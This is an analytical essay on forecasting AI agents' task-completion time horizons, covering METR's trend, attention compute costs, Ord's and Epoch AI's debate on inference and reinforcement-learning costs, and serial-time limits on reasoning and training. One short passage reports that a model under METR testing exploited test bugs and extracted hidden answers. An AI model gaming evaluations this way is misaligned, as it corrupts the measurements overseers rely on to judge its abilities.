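Many newer forecasts start from the length of task that models can already complete. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times as the tasks' lengths. They then fitted a curve to a model's success rate as tasks got longer. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

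The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In new estimates that METR (2026) published in January, based on 228 tasks, the rate depends heavily on the starting year. The most recent estimate is in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week.

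| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 36 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 24 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 20 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 16 months |

The last column is calculated from the ratio of task lengths. A work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from a week to a year takes 5.6 doublings. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Going from one week to three takes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the rate in the November update.

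ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move these dates by little more than four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

Evidence also suggests that the fastest trend overstates the current rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, converted human time into difficulty for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates seem to fit this. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet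 in February 2025, doubling every 80 days. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. However, this comparison uses only three models, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

Long horizons are especially uncertain. Before the November update, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. The human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. In March, METR (2026) calculated that errors in task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons enough to require a correction of about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a correction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

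Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden answers, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

### Eight times the length, 64 times the attention

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, which makes it grow eightfold in a year, and that the number of tokens a model writes grows in proportion. By the formula for the cost of a chain of tokens, operations on the model's weights rise eightfold and operations on dense attention rise 64-fold. The effect on the total depends on the chain's length. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B that starts with 10,000 tokens per task, the calculation gives:

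| Year | Tokens per task | Total operations | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | |
| 1 | 80,000 | 9.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11-fold |
| 2 | 640,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 24-fold |
| 3 | 5,120,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 51-fold |

Meanwhile, computation is getting cheaper and models need less of it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If that decline applied equally to the cost of the weights and the cost of attention, then for the longest feasible task, the cost of the weights would stay about the same and the cost of attention would rise 6- to 13-fold a year.

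But the task is also eight times as long, and a person would charge eight times as much for it. Per hour of human work, the cost of the weights would fall 5- to 10-fold, while the cost of attention would be 0.8 to 1.6 times the previous year's. So even with fully dense attention, agents would not quickly become more expensive relative to people. But if the horizon doubled every 89 days, the attention cost per human hour would rise 17-fold before the fall in prices, which would no longer be enough to offset it.

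This comparison probably overstates how much falling prices help. Part of the fall comes from models that reach the same score with fewer tokens, while the example assumes token use rises with task length. The prices also come mostly from benchmarks with much shorter contexts, where attention is a small part of the cost.

Developers can also avoid the 64-fold increase. With periodic summaries, the computation for attention grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, and sparse attention greatly reduces the operations for each token.

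Parallel agents help if the work divides easily. Together, ten agents that each write a tenth of the tokens need a tenth of the attention operations that one agent would need, as long as they don't have to read each other's work. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running leading models at once.

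Easily divided work doesn't extend the time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Token use can also grow faster than the horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold in the seven years after GPT-2. Over the same period, the horizon grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds to a few hours.

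### Ord on failure rates and costs

Ord has questioned the horizon trend in several essays. In 2025 he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of success then halves every time the task gets longer by one 50 percent horizon, which is the per-step error formula applied to time. Under this model, an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on tasks about a third as long as its 50 percent horizon, and a 99 percent chance on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would therefore have an 80 percent chance on tasks of about 13 hours and a 99 percent chance on tasks of about 35 minutes.

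METR's results suggest that this describes averages better than individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused all the failures, most of these tasks would have had mixed results. The difference matters for costs because repeated attempts can overcome occasional slips but don't help with a task the model can't do.

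In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated how much an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. He used a METR chart in which the length of task each model can complete rises with spending and then levels off. At the cheapest point on each curve, costs ranged from $0.40 per human hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The models cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

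For GPT-5, this comes to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task takes a person 2.7 times as long, but running the model on it costs nearly 25 times as much. That growth is faster than quadratic, but it is little evidence about attention, because the chart shows a single model using more and more computation as it nears its limit. A model succeeds only half the time at its 50 percent horizon, so the average cost per success there is twice the cost per attempt.

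Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend increasingly shows what models can do regardless of cost, and practical use will fall further behind it. He also noted that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that may be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs that are easy to confuse. A model may use more computation because it does larger tasks, or because it uses more on a task of the same size. If larger tasks account for the whole rise, the cost per human hour need not change. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from an unsustainable rise in spending per task.

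Ord is also concerned about training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, an attempt provides at most one bit of information, even if it took a million tokens. Ordinary training on text gives feedback on every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning therefore provides a thousand to a million times less information per unit of computation than ordinary training does.

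Cotra's horizon length therefore still applies to this part of training. A task ten times as long gives a tenth as much information per token, and with dense attention the information per operation can be as little as a hundredth. Developers can reduce this loss by giving feedback on intermediate steps, such as whether each part of a program passes its tests. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than many bits about the exact wording of a web page.

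Ord argues that reinforcement learning was cheap to expand while it was a small part of training costs, but is no longer cheap to expand. Developers would then have to rely more on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He therefore expects the growth in computation that has driven recent AI progress to weaken substantially.

### Epoch AI's reply and evidence since then

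Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by enabling models to use longer outputs productively, but questions how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

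Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. If new abilities always cost ten times an acceptable price at first, practical use would lag by 12 to 17 months, but the lag would not grow. Ord's prediction of a growing lag holds only if the initial price keeps rising relative to what people will pay.

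The other disagreement concerns a graph that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation for each answer raised accuracy on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord inferred that matching the larger gain would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the graph has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. In one comparison of training methods, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from extra computation. If the same held for o1, the factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

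Epoch AI lists weaknesses in its own argument. Models may have a minimum size below which they lose general ability, small models trained to copy larger ones tend to be brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects demand for long-context agents to raise the price of the best models, even as cheaper models catch up.

Newer figures support both sides. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, released two and a half months earlier, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Spending is also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. At Ord's rate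 for an engineer, $2,400 would pay for 20 hours of human work. OpenAI bears the cost itself and doesn't pay list prices, so this isn't evidence that other companies would spend as much.

On many tasks, agents' low success rate is a bigger obstacle than their price. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that gives agents up to eight hours for each realistic professional task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, at an average of $51 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9 percent at $16. Safety filters lowered some models' scores, but every model scored zero in law. A user would gladly pay $51 for a good day's legal work, so a lower price would change little until the models succeed more often.

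### Horizons on real work

Tests like METR's need tasks with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's trend give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

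If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam argues that the delay is longer because the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

On longer tasks, by contrast, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours between March and October, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the rate by about 10 points, while seven months of progress raised it by about 22. Progress therefore offset roughly two doublings of task length, or one every three to four months, which is close to METR's trend.

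The two findings cover different months, but both could hold for the same period, because a model can get better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. In OpenAI's figures, the task length at 80 percent success is only about an eighth of the length at 50 percent, whereas Ord's constant failure rate would make it about a third. It is therefore reasonable to use the faster trend to forecast work that someone will check, but the slower one is necessary for work that nobody checks.

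### How long a serial chain takes

A long chain of reasoning takes time to generate, however much money a developer has. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of ten million tokens takes 28 hours. If chains grew eightfold a year, one would take nine days after one year and 74 days after two. Extra agents and summaries don't reduce the time a single chain takes, but faster hardware does. So does speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

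Dense attention would make even 100 tokens per second hard to sustain. At the end of a ten-million-token chain, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B would have to read about 5 terabytes of cache for every new token. Generating 100 tokens per second for a single chain would take the memory bandwidth of more than a hundred Nvidia H200 processors. At the rates calculated for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sparse attention would read only about 4 gigabytes per token.

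People also take longer on longer tasks, so slow chains do not by themselves make agents less competitive. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents keep that advantage if the number of tokens grows in proportion to human time and generation speed stays the same. The delay matters more for forecasts of sudden progress, in which AI systems do years of research in weeks. If each of ten experiments requires a 28-hour chain and depends on the result of the one before, the ten take almost 12 days, however many agents are available.

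Training has a similar limit. A model learns in a series of updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced. During each update, data has to pass forward and then backward through every layer, and moving it between processors takes time. Developers can process more text per update by adding processors, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update. The length of a training run therefore limits how many updates it can include and how much useful computation it can do.

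Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph calculated this limit in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They found that, for a three-month run, moving data starts to reduce efficiency substantially at around 10²⁸ operations, and that runs above about 10³¹ operations are infeasible. The higher figure is roughly 260,000 times the computation Meta used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. If training computation grew fivefold a year from that level, developers would reach the limit in about 2032. Longer runs or faster connections between processors would raise the limit.

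Reinforcement learning on long tasks could run short of time much earlier. If every attempt takes ten hours and each update has to wait for the results, a 90-day run allows only 216 updates. If each attempt takes a week, it allows 12. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but those attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, which is more outdated the longer the tasks are.

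### Where theorems enter the forecasts

None of these forecasts depends on a theorem from complexity theory. Cotra combines measured scaling trends with an assumption about feedback. METR and Anthropic extrapolate a trend in test results, and Ord and Epoch AI disagree mainly about trends in cost. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive their limit mathematically, but they assume hardware and training methods that engineers can change.

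The 64-fold increase is exact for dense attention if token use rises eightfold, but it applies only to that method. To show that no other method could avoid it, a forecaster would have to rely on the theorems that rule out truly subquadratic attention, which depend on unproven conjectures. The forecaster would also have to show that long tasks contain the worst cases those theorems describe, and that agents can't do the tasks with summaries or short contexts.

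Theory gives somewhat better support to the assumption that tokens grow in proportion to the task. Amiri and colleagues proved that the chain of thought in transformers with hard attention must grow at least in proportion to the input, but only for problems like parity and tracking cups, where every item can change the answer. A software engineer can ignore most of a project's code most of the time, and nobody has measured how much of a week's work must be done in sequence.
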